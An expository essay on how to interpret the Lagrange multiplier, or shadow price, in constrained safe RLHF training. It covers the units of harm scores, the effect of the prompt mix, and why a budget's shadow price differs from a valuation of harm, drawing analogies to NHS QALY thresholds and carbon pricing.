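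By Everett's theorem, 0.605 is still the correct shadow price for a budget of −4.131. It is measured in helpfulness alone, because choosing from a finished set of 20 responses involves no KL penalty. The method also always finds the response with the highest r − λc, which limits how much helpfulness can differ between two rows of the table. Lowering λ from 1.662 to 0.605 raises average harm by 0.245. If both rows use the same sets of responses, average helpfulness must rise by at least 0.605 × 0.245, or 0.15 points, since otherwise the selection made at λ = 1.662 would have had a higher average of r − 0.605c. By the same reasoning at λ = 1.662, it can rise by at most 0.41 points. Training a network offers no such certainty, because nobody can list all the policies it might have reached.

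The two evaluations of LARA gave different results on how much λ matters. Chittepu and colleagues compared λ = 0, 0.6 and 2 on 1,024 test prompts. When they scored the responses with separate reward and cost models, the λ = 0 responses were highly harmful, and λ = 2 reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, its ratings hardly changed with λ.

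They attribute this to the correlation between the two ratings across all the methods they tested, which was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini mostly rates overall quality, so it would miss a trade in which one quality improves as the other declines. But GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings did rise steadily when they increased λ in a different method, which steers the model token by token. GPT-4o-mini can therefore detect some changes in harm, and those produced by choosing among 20 responses may have been too small for it to detect. If so, λ* = 0.6 is a sound price between two trained scores, but the trade it describes is hard to detect with any other measure.

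### Penalties on excess harm only

Some methods replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty coefficient, κ, as Certifiable Safe RLHF does. If the penalty applies only to average harm above the budget, the objective is:

J(π) − κ · max(0, C(π) − τ)

Any κ above λ* leads to the same best policies. If a policy exceeds the budget by e, the bounding inequality implies that its value J is at most V(τ) + λ*e. Subtracting the penalty κe leaves at most V(τ) − (κ − λ*)e, which is below V(τ). A policy within the budget can reach V(τ) without a penalty, so it scores higher.

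In the locked-door example at τ = 2, the shadow price λ* is 1. With either κ = 1.5 or κ = 100, the best policy gives one third full answers and two thirds cautious ones. With κ = 0.5, the best policy always gives the full answer, because the 2 extra points of helpfulness outweigh a penalty of 1. A developer's report that κ = 100 therefore shows only that λ* is at most 100, and only if training found the best policy and that policy stayed within the budget.

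The seven fixed weights in Dai and colleagues' comparison instead penalize every unit of harm, so each weight is the shadow price for a budget equal to the harm the fully trained model causes. Penalizing only harm above the budget doesn't reveal the price, but the weight is easier to set because one that is too high still produces the right policy. This kind of penalty also removes the tie at λ = 1 in the locked-door example.

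The result changes if the penalty applies to each response's excess harm and training includes a KL penalty. Every response the reference model might give then keeps some probability at any finite κ, and raising κ always lowers the probability of the harmful ones, so there is no longer a threshold above which κ stops having an effect. But the developer still chooses κ, and it is a price on average excess harm rather than average harm.

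### Checking a reported multiplier

The most direct way to check a multiplier is to train models at two nearby budgets and compare the change in the objective with λ* times the change in the budget. This requires a lot of compute and very precise measurements. Suppose λ* is 0.6 and the second budget is 0.1 higher, so the predicted gain is at most 0.06 points. If the scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 3 points, evaluating 1,024 responses from each model gives a standard error of about 0.13 for the difference. Reducing this to 0.01 would take about 180,000 responses from each model, and chance differences between training runs would add further noise. A larger change in the budget makes the gain easier to detect, but λ* then gives only an upper limit on that gain.

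A cheaper check needs only one trained model. If the model is the best policy for λ*, the formula for that policy implies that, for all responses to the same prompt:

r − β · ln(π/π_ref) = λ* · c + a constant

The developer can sample several responses to each prompt and plot the left-hand side against the harm score. The points for each prompt should lie on a straight line whose slope is λ*. For Safe RLHF, the KL weight (β/2)(1 + λ) replaces β, and the supervised loss would push the points somewhat off the line.

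In the two-response example with β = 1 and a budget of 0.2, λ* is 3.39. If the trained model complies 20 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is 2.92 for complying and −0.47 for refusing. The difference in harm is 1, so the slope is 3.39, which matches λ*. If training stopped early, when λ had already reached 3.39 but the model still complied 30 per cent of the time, the slope would be 2.85, which is the price for a budget of 0.3. The developer would know from the mismatch that the policy had not fully adjusted to λ, and that 3.39 was not yet the price of harm for the trained model.

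## What a unit of harm measures

Even when λ* is computed exactly, it is a shadow price per point on a scoring model's scale. The argument from multiplier to worth therefore needs its third premise, that a point on each scale stands for a definite amount of helpfulness or harm. Safe RLHF derives its scores from crowdworkers' rankings and yes-or-no labels, so what a point means depends on those judgments.

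### What a one-point difference means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that an annotator ranks the higher-scoring response above the other. A gap of 1 gives odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 gives about 7.4 to 1. The multiplier is therefore the log-odds for helpfulness divided by the log-odds for harm.

Suppose λ* is 2 and annotators would rank response A as more harmful than response B 73 per cent of the time, or with odds of 2.7 to 1. The two responses have equal combined scores if annotators would rank A as more helpful 88 per cent of the time, or with odds of 7.4 to 1. With the multiplier of 0.6 that Chittepu and colleagues estimated for a small Llama model, A would only need to be ranked as more helpful 65 per cent of the time, or with odds of 1.8 to 1.

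These odds measure how reliably people rank one response above another, and people can be sure of a ranking even when little is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements. One corrects an obvious spelling error, and the other replaces dangerously wrong medical advice with accurate information. People choose the improved response almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same value.

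A swear word can change a response's harm score more than a lethal dose of poison does. Nearly all annotators will agree that a response is more harmful with a swear word than without it, so the gap in scores is large. But if two responses about a poison differ only in the dose, and annotators don't know which dose is lethal, they will split evenly and the two responses will get the same score.

Preference datasets also usually compare any two responses only once, as Whitfill and Slocum note, so nobody observes the odds for a particular pair. The scoring model has to estimate them from other pairs.

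Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on such rankings can always find the model the developer would most prefer, because the rankings don't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another. Training under a shared harm budget makes that kind of trade whenever it moves harm from the locked-door prompt to the medicine prompt.

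### Fitting the harm scores

Dai and colleagues fit their cost model by minimising the sum of two losses. The ranking loss applies to each pair of responses to a prompt. If crowdworkers ranked response a as more harmful than response b, it is:

−ln σ(c_a − c_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, so it is small when a scores well above b. The label loss uses the crowdworkers' safety labels, with s = +1 for an unsafe response and s = −1 for a safe one:

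−ln σ(s_a · c_a) − ln σ(s_b · c_b)

Adding 5 to both responses' scores would leave the ranking loss unchanged, so rankings alone do not determine where zero lies. The label loss sets zero by pushing unsafe responses above it and safe ones below. Dai and colleagues interpret this loss as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. On this reading, a score of c gives odds of e^c to 1 that a crowdworker would label the response unsafe. Their harm budget in the later rounds was −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 per cent.

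Without labels, the zero point could differ from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues point out that two scoring models can fit the same rankings even if one adds to each score an amount that depends only on the prompt. If one model adds 2 points of harm to every response on half of the prompts, the average rises by 1, so a budget of 2 allows only as much harm as a budget of 1 would without the extra points. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the trained model to improve on the reference model by a set amount. The extra points raise both models' average scores equally, so they cancel.

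The labels determine which side of zero a response belongs on, but they give little information about how bad it is. In Safe RLHF, a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include offensive language, controversial politics, privacy violations, terrorism and child abuse. A response gets the same unsafe label whether it fails in one category or several, and whether the likely result is an insult or a death.

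Suppose 98 per cent of crowdworkers would label a crude insult unsafe, while only half would notice that a recommended drug dose is dangerous. If the scores followed the labels alone, the insult would score 3.9 and the dose 0. With λ* = 1, training would subtract 3.9 points from the insult's reward and nothing from the dose's.

Rankings correct some of this, because crowdworkers who recognise a severe harm will usually rank it above a mild one. Dai and colleagues tested how much the rankings add by training a policy with the output of a plain safety classifier as its harm score. The classifier's score improved harmlessness much less than the combined model's did. Harm scores therefore probably rise with severity, at least where crowdworkers can see it, but neither loss makes them rise in proportion to it.

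The cost model is also better at getting the sign of a response's cost right, which classifies the response as safe or unsafe, than at ranking responses by harm. Dai and colleagues trained "unified" models on balanced data from all three rounds and compared their output with crowdworkers' answers on held-out data. The unified cost model classified 85.83 per cent of responses correctly as safe or unsafe, but ranked only 70.44 per cent of pairs correctly for harm. The unified reward model ranked 73.95 per cent of pairs correctly for helpfulness. A multiplier depends on the distances between scores, and a model that misorders three pairs in ten measures those distances poorly. Some of these errors reflect disagreement among the crowdworkers, whose agreement rate was 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety.

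*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes some of the misclassified responses to the ranking loss. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 pairs to rank but only k labels. The paper argues that with as few as five responses, the rankings can push the score of a response that crowdworkers labelled safe above zero, merely because the other responses were safer. This may overstate the problem, because the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes the labels of both responses in every pair, so the weight on the labels grows as fast as the weight on the rankings.

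The paper's examples of wrong scores do not depend on that argument. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says to call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this response 0.80, on the unsafe side. In another, the response refuses to help extract information from government databases and calls such methods "dangerous and unethical". This refusal scores 0.70, apparently because the model scores the words and not what the response does.

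The proposed remedy is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which scores each response between 0 and 1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports that the classifier matches human safety judgements about 92 per cent of the time. Its scores may have a better zero point, but a score near 1 means only that the classifier assigns a high probability to the response being unsafe.

### A new unit or a new problem

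Suppose a developer multiplies every harm score in the locked-door example by 10. The cautious answer now has a harm score of 10 and the full answer 40. If the budget also rises from 2 to 20, the same policies stay within it, and the best one still gives the full answer a third of the time. But λ* falls from 1 to 0.1, so the combined score r − λ*c stays the same for every response. For the full answer, for example, λ*c was 1 × 4 and is now 0.1 × 40, which is also 4.

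Multiplying the harm scores and the budget by a positive number a divides λ* by a. Adding the same constant to every harm score and to the budget leaves λ* unchanged. Both only change the scale on which harm is measured, so neither affects how the model behaves. If one developer reports a multiplier of 0.1 and another reports 1, that is therefore no evidence that the first cares less about harm.

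Annotators can change the unit of harm without anyone intending it. Suppose two annotators agree on 66.5 per cent of harm rankings, and all pairs are equally clear. Each annotator must then choose the more common answer about 79 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.3 points between the two harm scores. If better instructions raised agreement to 80 per cent, each would choose the more common answer about 89 per cent of the time, and the gap would grow to 2.1 points. If every harm score and the budget grew in the same proportion as the gap, λ* would fall by more than a third, although the responses would be as harmful as before.

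A nonlinear rescaling keeps the order of the scores but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them, which can change the best policy. Suppose the developer squares the three harm scores in the example to get 0, 1 and 16, and squares the budget to get 4. The best policy now gives the full answer a fifth of the time instead of a third. λ* is 0.2, because replacing a cautious answer with a full one adds 3 points of helpfulness and 15 of harm.

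A budget of 6 on the squared scale would bring back the old policy, but the charges would still differ:

| Change of response | Charge on the original scale (λ* = 1) | Charge on the squared scale (λ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cautious answer | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cautious to full answer | 3 | 3 |

Sometimes no budget can restore the old policy. Suppose a classifier is certain that both the cautious and the full answer are unsafe and gives each a harm score of 1. The full answer is more helpful for the same score, so the best policy never gives the cautious one. With a budget of 0.5, it gives the full answer half the time and refuses otherwise. On the original scale, its average harm score is 2, four times that of a policy that gives the cautious answer half the time and refuses otherwise.

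Safe RLHF's training settings also rescale the scores nonlinearly, shrinking large differences much more than small ones. Dai and colleagues fitted the scoring models with no penalty on large scores in the first round, then added a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared score in the second and third. The effect is easiest to calculate for the reward model, which has no label loss. If annotators always prefer one of two responses, the best-fitting gap between their scores is unlimited without the penalty and about 3.9 with it. If annotators prefer one response 70 per cent of the time, the penalty only reduces the gap from 0.85 to 0.83.

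### The mix of prompts

λ* depends on the mix of prompts, as the medicine example showed, and even harmless prompts affect it. Suppose a share p of users ask about the locked door and the rest ask for things like cake recipes, where every response has a harm score of 0. The budget is an average of 0.5 over all prompts, which allows an average of 0.5/p on the door prompts.

| Share of door prompts (p) | Average harm allowed on them | Best policy on them | λ* |
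|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Half refusals, half cautious answers | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2 | Two thirds cautious, one third full | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | Always full | 0 |

The three responses and their scores are the same in every row. The price falls from 6 to 0 because harmless prompts use none of the harm budget, which leaves more of it for the door prompts. If the developer instead set a limit for the door prompts alone, the number of cake recipes would not affect the best policy on those prompts or the price per point of harm that produces it.

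In Safe RLHF, harmless responses usually score below zero, which makes the effect stronger. If every cake recipe had a harm score of −1, an average budget of 0.5 at p = 0.25 would allow an average harm of 5 on the door prompts, and λ* would fall from 1 to 0. Negative scores partly reflect how sure the cost model is that a response is safe, so greater certainty about cake recipes can lower the harm penalty on instructions for opening locks.

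Dai and colleagues adjusted the proportions of four kinds of prompts at the start of each round: prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled well, safety prompts it still got wrong, and researchers' attack prompts. This is a sensible way to find and fix failures, but the resulting multiplier is the price for a training set they designed, not for the questions users send.

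The same difficulty affects the prompts that researchers write for safety tests. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) warns that its prompts, which annotators wrote to cover four kinds of harm at four levels of severity, do not show how common harm is in ordinary use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes correcting failure rates by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse in each category by how often that category occurs in real use. A developer who wanted a realistic λ* would have to weight the prompts this way before solving for it. Adjusting λ* afterwards would not work, because the price in the table does not change in proportion to p.

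### Which multipliers can be compared

Two multipliers can be compared directly if they come from the same reward and cost models, prompts, reference model and KL penalty. Any difference between them is then due to the budget. Huang and colleagues estimated multipliers for eight safety margins under these conditions, and Chittepu and colleagues did so for one Llama model at several harm budgets. In both cases, a higher multiplier means that relaxing the budget slightly would gain more.

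Multipliers from the three rounds of Safe RLHF cannot be compared in this way, because each round solved a different problem. The new scoring models, and the penalty on large scores from the second round, may also have changed the unit of harm. Multipliers from different studies are even harder to compare. The 0.6 from Chittepu and colleagues depends on their own scoring models, so a study with a multiplier of 1.2 does not necessarily treat harm as twice as serious.

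If two studies differ only in their cost models, a developer can check whether their units of harm are convertible by scoring the same responses with both models. If a plot of one set of scores against the other is close to a straight line, the slope of the line converts one unit into the other. For example, if study B's harm scores rise by 2 points for every 1-point rise in study A's, the developer must double B's multiplier before comparing it with A's. If the points lie on a curve or are widely scattered, no single factor converts the units, because the two models give large score differences to different pairs of responses.

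### Anchoring the harm scale

Harm scores have arbitrary units, but developers could fix this by tying the scores to rated severity or expected injury. Thermometers became comparable in the same way, once their makers tied the scales to fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water.

There is some evidence that existing harm scores agree with human judgement. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, asked annotators to grade the safety of responses and compared the grades with a cost model's scores. They called the scores "well-calibrated". A score of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, which was also the annotators' boundary between unsafe and safe. This supports the zero point and the general order of the scores, but it does not show that equal gaps in score mean equal amounts of harm, because the grades have no fixed spacing either.

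Severity scales describe the harm itself. Ji and colleagues define three levels by how far the harm spreads and what it takes to recover. Minor harm is brief and needs no outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention, and severe harm often affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. The model they trained to recognise these levels was right 85 per cent of the time overall, but it correctly identified only 64 per cent of the severe cases.

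More recent work uses finer scales:

- In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), human annotators rated responses from 1, for no harm, to 5, for severe and potentially irreversible harm. Each response received between 12 and 16 ratings on average, depending on the phase of the study.
- In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o rated the intent behind each request from 0 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 death or catastrophe.
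- In *CAPSafe* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical agents, two language models rated hazards from 1 to 10. People agreed with the resulting order in 28 of 30 pairs, although every pair came from two different severity levels, which leaves out the closest calls.

Researchers built these scales to evaluate models, so a developer would still have to fit a cost model to one of them. The ratings also need checking when another language model supplies them, since GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ in one of the tests by Chittepu and colleagues. A limit on average severity also treats the ratings as amounts that can be added. On a scale like *MME-Safety*'s, three responses with minor, reversible harm (3 points each) have the same total as one lethal response (9 points) and two harmless ones, though few people would consider the two sets equally harmful.

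The numbers would have a definite meaning if they measured expected injury, which is the probability of each possible injury multiplied by its severity, then added up. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines severity and likelihood in one grade with four levels, from negligible to high. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses one rating from 1 to 7 for how likely a piece of advice is to harm a particular user and another for how severe the harm would be. Multiplying these two ratings would not give an expected injury, because a likelihood rating of 6 does not mean three times the probability of a rating of 2. The raters would have to estimate actual probabilities.

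Whitfill and Slocum anchored their scale to money by asking five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one. They collected more than 25,000 answers, and the annotators reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better response. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on rankings, which suggests that rankings leave out much of what people can say about the size of a difference. However, the payments were hypothetical and measured overall improvement rather than harm. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each annotator's answers by the standard deviation of those answers, so the final data are not in dollars.

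Injury counts would be a good anchor for the harm scores in the locked-door example. Suppose a developer finds that the cautious answer leads to 1 injury per million answers and the full answer leads to 20. If the injuries are equally serious, the harm scores become 0, 1 and 20 instead of 0, 1 and 4. With a budget of 2 injuries per million answers, the best policy gives the full answer about one time in 19. The policy that met the old budget of 2 gave it one time in three and would cause about 7.3 injuries per million answers. λ* is now 0.16 points of helpfulness per injury per million answers. Another developer who counts the same injuries can use the same unit of harm.

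Even with anchoring, λ* would still depend on the mix of prompts, the mix of users, the reference model and the KL penalty. In this example, with an average budget of 0.5 injuries per million prompts, λ* is 6 if every user asks about the door and 0.16 if a quarter do. The mix of users matters because the same advice can be more dangerous to some people than to others. *Safe for Whom?* gives the example of telling someone with no income to take on a large debt.

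The helpfulness score would also need an anchor. Until it had one, the price would be in log-odds per injury, and it would still change if annotators ranked helpfulness more or less consistently.

A better unit does not make the cost model more accurate either. Training favours responses with a high r − λ*c, and these include responses whose harm the cost model has underestimated. Even if the scores were perfect, the budget would limit only average harm, which can stay within the budget when a rare response is severely harmful.

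## From the rate of exchange to a judgement of worth

Even an exact multiplier, with both scores in units that everyone accepts, may describe only what training can do. The fourth premise of the argument from multiplier to worth is that the rate at which training can trade harm for helpfulness is also the rate at which people should value one against the other. Economists treat these as two separate rates, which agree only if someone chose the budget in a particular way.

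### Two rates of exchange

The rate of transformation is the extra helpfulness that the best attainable policies provide per unit of extra harm, for a small increase in harm. It is the slope of the value function V, so it equals λ* wherever V has a single slope.

The rate of substitution is the extra helpfulness that would just make up for a little more harm, in the eyes of someone who cares about both. Let H be average helpfulness and C average harm. A welfare function, W(H, C), gives a higher number to combinations the person prefers, so it rises with H and falls with C. Write W_H and W_C for its slopes in the two directions. A small change in both quantities leaves the person equally well satisfied if W_H · ΔH + W_C · ΔC = 0, which gives:

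rate of substitution = ΔH/ΔC = −W_C / W_H

For W = H − 3C, the rate is 3 everywhere. (The examples in this section have no KL penalty. With one, H would stand for helpfulness minus the penalty.)

The calculation of λ* does not use W, so in the locked-door example at a budget of 2, λ* is 1 for everyone. Someone with a rate of substitution of 3 should want a lower budget, because the last point of harm brought only 1 point of helpfulness and they would require 3. Someone with a rate of 0.5 should want a higher budget. Both can accept the same multiplier and still disagree about whether the model is too harmful.

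The two rates are easy to confuse because competitive markets tend to make them equal. If a loaf costs as much as two rolls, shoppers buy loaves until one more is worth just two rolls to them, and bakers adjust their output until making one more loaf means making two fewer rolls. The price then reflects both how shoppers value bread and what bakers give up to make it. A harm budget has no such market. The user who gets a helpful answer about locks does not bear the harm of the burglary that may follow, and the burgled householder had no chance to refuse the trade. The two rates will be equal only if whoever sets the budget chooses a level that makes them equal.

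### When the two rates agree

Suppose the person setting the budget knows V and picks the τ that maximises W(V(τ), τ). If V and W are smooth, the best policy uses the whole budget, and the best budget is not at either end of the range, the derivative there must be zero:

W_H · V′(τ) + W_C = 0

V′(τ) = −W_C / W_H

The left-hand side is λ*, by the envelope result, and the right-hand side is the rate of substitution. If λ* exceeded this rate, a slightly larger budget would gain more helpfulness than the setter requires as compensation, so W would rise. If λ* were below it, a slightly smaller budget would raise W. When V and W are both concave, any budget at which the two rates are equal maximizes W.

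At a kink, the condition gives a range. For a setter with W = H − 3C, the locked-door example looks like this:

| Budget (τ) | Helpfulness V(τ) | Welfare V(τ) − 3τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | −3 |

The best budget is 1, where every multiplier from 1 to 6 is optimal. The setter's rate of 3 lies in that range, but a setter with a rate of 1.5 or 5 would have chosen the same budget, so an observer who sees only the budget can't tell which of these rates the setter has. If the observer takes the multiplier from a solver, it may be 1 or 6, which matches none of the three rates.

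An unused budget is similarly uninformative. At τ = 5, the best policy always gives the full answer and λ* is zero. Any setter with a rate between 0 and 1 would be content with this policy, since moving from cautious to full answers gains 1 point of helpfulness per point of harm. A price of zero therefore doesn't imply that the setter gives harm no weight.

Even when V is smooth and the budget is ideally chosen, λ* equals the setter's rate of substitution at only one point. In the earlier example of a model that varies its level of detail, V(τ) = 8τ − τ² and λ* = 4 at τ = 2. A setter with W = H − 4C would choose this budget, and so would a setter with W = H − C², for whom each further unit of harm is worse than the last. Both have a rate of 4 at a harm score of 2, but at a harm score of 3 the first still has a rate of 4 and the second has a rate of 6. To remove all the harm at a score of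 2, the first would give up 8 points of helpfulness and the second only 4.

### Reading a value off a budget

The welfare condition invites people to reason backwards. If a well-chosen budget makes the two rates agree, then perhaps anyone who sets a budget thereby reveals what harm is worth to them. Economists reason in this way about shoppers, inferring preferences from purchases. Applied to a harm budget, the argument runs:

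1. The setter has a consistent ranking of combinations of average helpfulness and average harm, which a welfare function W can represent.
2. The setter knew how much helpfulness each budget would allow, which means knowing V.
3. The setter was free to choose any budget and chose the one with the highest W.
4. At that budget, λ* equals the setter's rate of substitution.

Conclusion: the setter values a unit of harm at λ* units of helpfulness.

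The fourth step follows from the others wherever V is smooth. The weak points are the assumptions that the setter has enough knowledge and freedom, and that the setter's ranking depends only on averages. The assumption about averages fails for a setter who fears one catastrophic response more than many mildly harmful ones.

Developers rarely know V, because they usually fix the budget first and find the multiplier by training, as Dai and colleagues did. A small change in the budget can then change the multiplier greatly. In Chittepu and colleagues' results, the estimated multiplier rose from 1.7 at a budget of −4.25 to 17.4 at −4.50. A developer who hadn't seen those figures might choose −4.50 because it is a rounder number, and would then appear to give harm ten times as much weight as one who chose −4.25.

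A defender of the argument can answer that a developer who sees the shadow price afterwards and keeps the budget has endorsed that price. This is a better inference, since the developer now knows something about V, but it only works if the developer could realistically have changed the budget. Retraining costs money, and a developer who keeps a budget because the launch is next week hasn't shown that they accept the price.

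A developer doesn't freely choose a budget that comes from law, convention or convenience. In Safe RLHF, people with very different views about harm could all start with a budget of zero, because it is the safety boundary and so an obvious first choice. If the budget is a legal limit, the legislators chose it, and they knew even less about V than the developer did. The same limit would also apply to many models, each with its own shadow price, and the legislators can't have valued the same harm at all those prices.

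Another difficulty is that the inference makes every budget look optimal. In the locked-door example, a budget of 0.5 implies a value of 6, and a budget of 2 implies a value of 1. For any budget τ, the welfare function W = H − λ*(τ) · C has its maximum at τ, so whatever budget the setter chooses is the best one according to the value inferred from it. A developer who infers a value from the budget and then uses that value to defend the budget is arguing in a circle. Determining whether 0.5 or 2 is the better budget requires a rate of substitution that was not derived from the budget.

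The multiplier can also change when values stay the same. Suppose better training makes the cautious answer about the lock more useful, raising its helpfulness score from 6 to 8 with the same harm score of 1. Full answers now add only 1 point of helpfulness for 3 points of harm, so at a budget of 2 the multiplier falls from 1 to 1/3. At a budget of 0.5 it rises from 6 to 8. On the revealed-valuation reading, the improvement made harm matter less to a developer with a budget of 2 and more to one with a budget of 0.5, though neither changed its values. A setter with a constant rate of 0.8 would want a budget of 4 before the improvement and 1 after it, so keeping the same values can require changing the budget.

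Even if every step held, the conclusion would only be about what the setter would accept. The setter may be a company that gains from helpful answers and bears little of the harm, and what such a company would accept is a poor guide to how heavily the people who suffer the harm would weigh it.

A weaker inference is still possible if a setter sees the helpfulness and harm of several policies before picking one, because the choice puts bounds on the setter's rate of exchange. Assuming a constant rate, someone who picks the cautious policy (6, 1) over refusal (0, 0) has a rate of at most 6, and someone who picks it over the full policy (9, 4) has a rate of at least 1. These bounds come from comparisons the setter actually made, so they don't require assuming that the setter solved an optimisation problem.

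### Three prices for a year of health

British health policy has a separate number for each of the two rates, and a third number that is neither. The National Health Service (NHS) tries to produce as much health as it can on a limited budget. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Money is the limited quantity here, as harm is in training, and health takes the place of helpfulness. The multiplier is the health gained per extra pound, though health economists usually quote its inverse, the cost of one more QALY.

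Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) estimated this cost in *Methods for the estimation of the … cost-effectiveness threshold*. They related differences in spending between local NHS bodies to deaths from particular diseases, then extended the result to years of life and quality of life. Their central estimate was £12,936 per QALY, with a probability of 0.89 that the true figure was below £20,000. They also found that changes in spending had larger health effects where local bodies were under more financial pressure and more likely to be cutting than investing. A concave value function produces this pattern, with a higher price under a tighter budget.

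The health ministry uses a rounded version of this figure alongside a much larger one. An annex to the Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) puts the cost of a QALY at the margin of the NHS at £15,000 and its value to society at £70,000. The second figure is based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. The annex calls the two "distinct, but related concepts" and uses them for different purposes. In a worked example, a project costs the NHS £15 million and produces 1,200 QALYs. At £15,000 each, the same money would have produced 1,000 QALYs elsewhere, so the project's net gain is 200. At £70,000 each, those 200 are worth £14 million.

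Confusing the two numbers would lead to a bad decision. Suppose the £15 million project produced only 400 QALYs. The NHS would lose 1,000 QALYs elsewhere to fund it, but the project would still look worthwhile because 400 QALYs valued at £70,000 each come to £28 million.

| Figure | What it measures | Amount per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost in the NHS | Rate of transformation | £12,936, rounded to £15,000 |
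| Social value | Rate of substitution | £70,000 |
| Threshold for new treatments | Decision rule | £20,000–£30,000, now £25,000–£35,000 |

By the welfare condition, £15,000 and £70,000 would be equal if the NHS budget had been set to match society's valuation of health. The Department accepts that they are far apart and concludes that extra NHS spending is worth much more than it costs. On the revealed-valuation argument, the budget would instead show that society values a QALY at only about £15,000. *Caveat emptor NICE* comes close to this reading when it describes the estimate by Claxton and colleagues as the willingness to pay for a QALY "implicit in the expenditure patterns of the NHS". Australia's national medical research council makes a similar slip. According to *International lessons in new methods for grading and integrating cost effectiveness evidence*, it calls its threshold a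 "shadow price" but defines it as the most it is willing to pay for a health gain.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence in principle. The two figures are in prices of different years, 2016 for the £15,000 and 2020/21 for the £70,000, as ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* points out on behalf of the drug industry. Inflation between those years explains only a small part of the difference. The valuation is a much larger source of uncertainty. *The social value of a QALY* reports values from £10,000 to £70,000 from models based on the transport ministry's value of preventing a death, and the lowest of these would close the gap. Estimates of the marginal cost vary too. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists successive results from £18,317 down to a range of £5,000 to £10,000, and *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal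 really cause 229,000 excess deaths* objects that such figures are modelled counterfactuals and not measurements. The same objection applies to a multiplier estimated from a sample of responses. The two quantities are still different despite this uncertainty, because better spending data would improve the estimate of the marginal cost, while better surveys would improve the valuation.

The third number is the threshold used by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for NHS use. NICE compares a new drug's cost per QALY with this threshold, which for two decades was £20,000 to £30,000. NICE's manual ties the threshold to the health that a new drug displaces elsewhere, so in theory it is the rate of transformation, but in practice it never was. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative, Not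 Informative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) traces the range to deliberation in NICE's early years, when no estimates of the displaced health existed.

The latest change to the threshold had little to do with either rate. In December 2025 the British government agreed to spend more on new medicines as part of a trade deal in which the United States dropped tariffs on British drugs. The BMJ Group reports that ministers instructed NICE to use a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 for the same health benefits from April 2026. NICE expects this to allow three to five more approvals a year. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues complain that nobody had shown, or even claimed, that the NHS had become less productive. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) defends the change on the grounds that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" which determines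 how much of the health budget goes to new treatments.

That defence is coherent, and the Office of Health Economics agrees that a threshold should reflect wider aims such as innovation and growth. But if ministers did weigh exports and investment, the new figure includes the value they place on them. It is then the result of a bargain over several goods, and it would be a mistake to read it as the price of health alone. A harm budget that a company's safety team, lawyers and sales staff negotiate can be misread in the same way.

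### Carbon prices from targets and from damages

Governments that appraise a new road or power station can value each tonne of carbon dioxide in two ways. The social cost of carbon is the damage that one more tonne does, through heat, floods and lost harvests, converted into money. A target-consistent value is the cost per tonne of the most expensive measure needed to keep emissions within a target. This value is the target's shadow price, and it depends on technology and on how strict the target is.

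Suppose a country must cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes and starts with the cheapest measures. The last tonne costs £150 to avoid, while the estimated damage from a tonne is £100. If cheaper heat pumps bring that cost down to £80, the target-consistent value falls by almost half, although a tonne of carbon dioxide does as much damage as before. If the government tightens the target instead, the value rises, again with no new finding about the climate. The two values agree when the target is set so that the cost of avoiding the last tonne equals the damage it would do, which is the welfare condition again.

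In 2009 the British government switched from the social cost of carbon to target-consistent values in its own appraisals. Estimates of damage were very uncertain, and the country had put its targets into law. The choice makes sense for a department that has to respect the target. If one project emits an extra tonne, someone else must avoid a tonne, and the target-consistent value is the cost of doing so. But that value shouldn't be used to decide whether the target is right, because a stricter target would raise it and so always make carbon seem more harmful than people had thought.

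The multiplier in training works the same way. Penalising harm at the same rate λ* on every prompt allocates a fixed harm budget to the prompts where harm gains the most helpfulness. Whether the budget should be larger or smaller depends on the damage the harm does, which λ* does not measure.

### The price of a year of life in different rules

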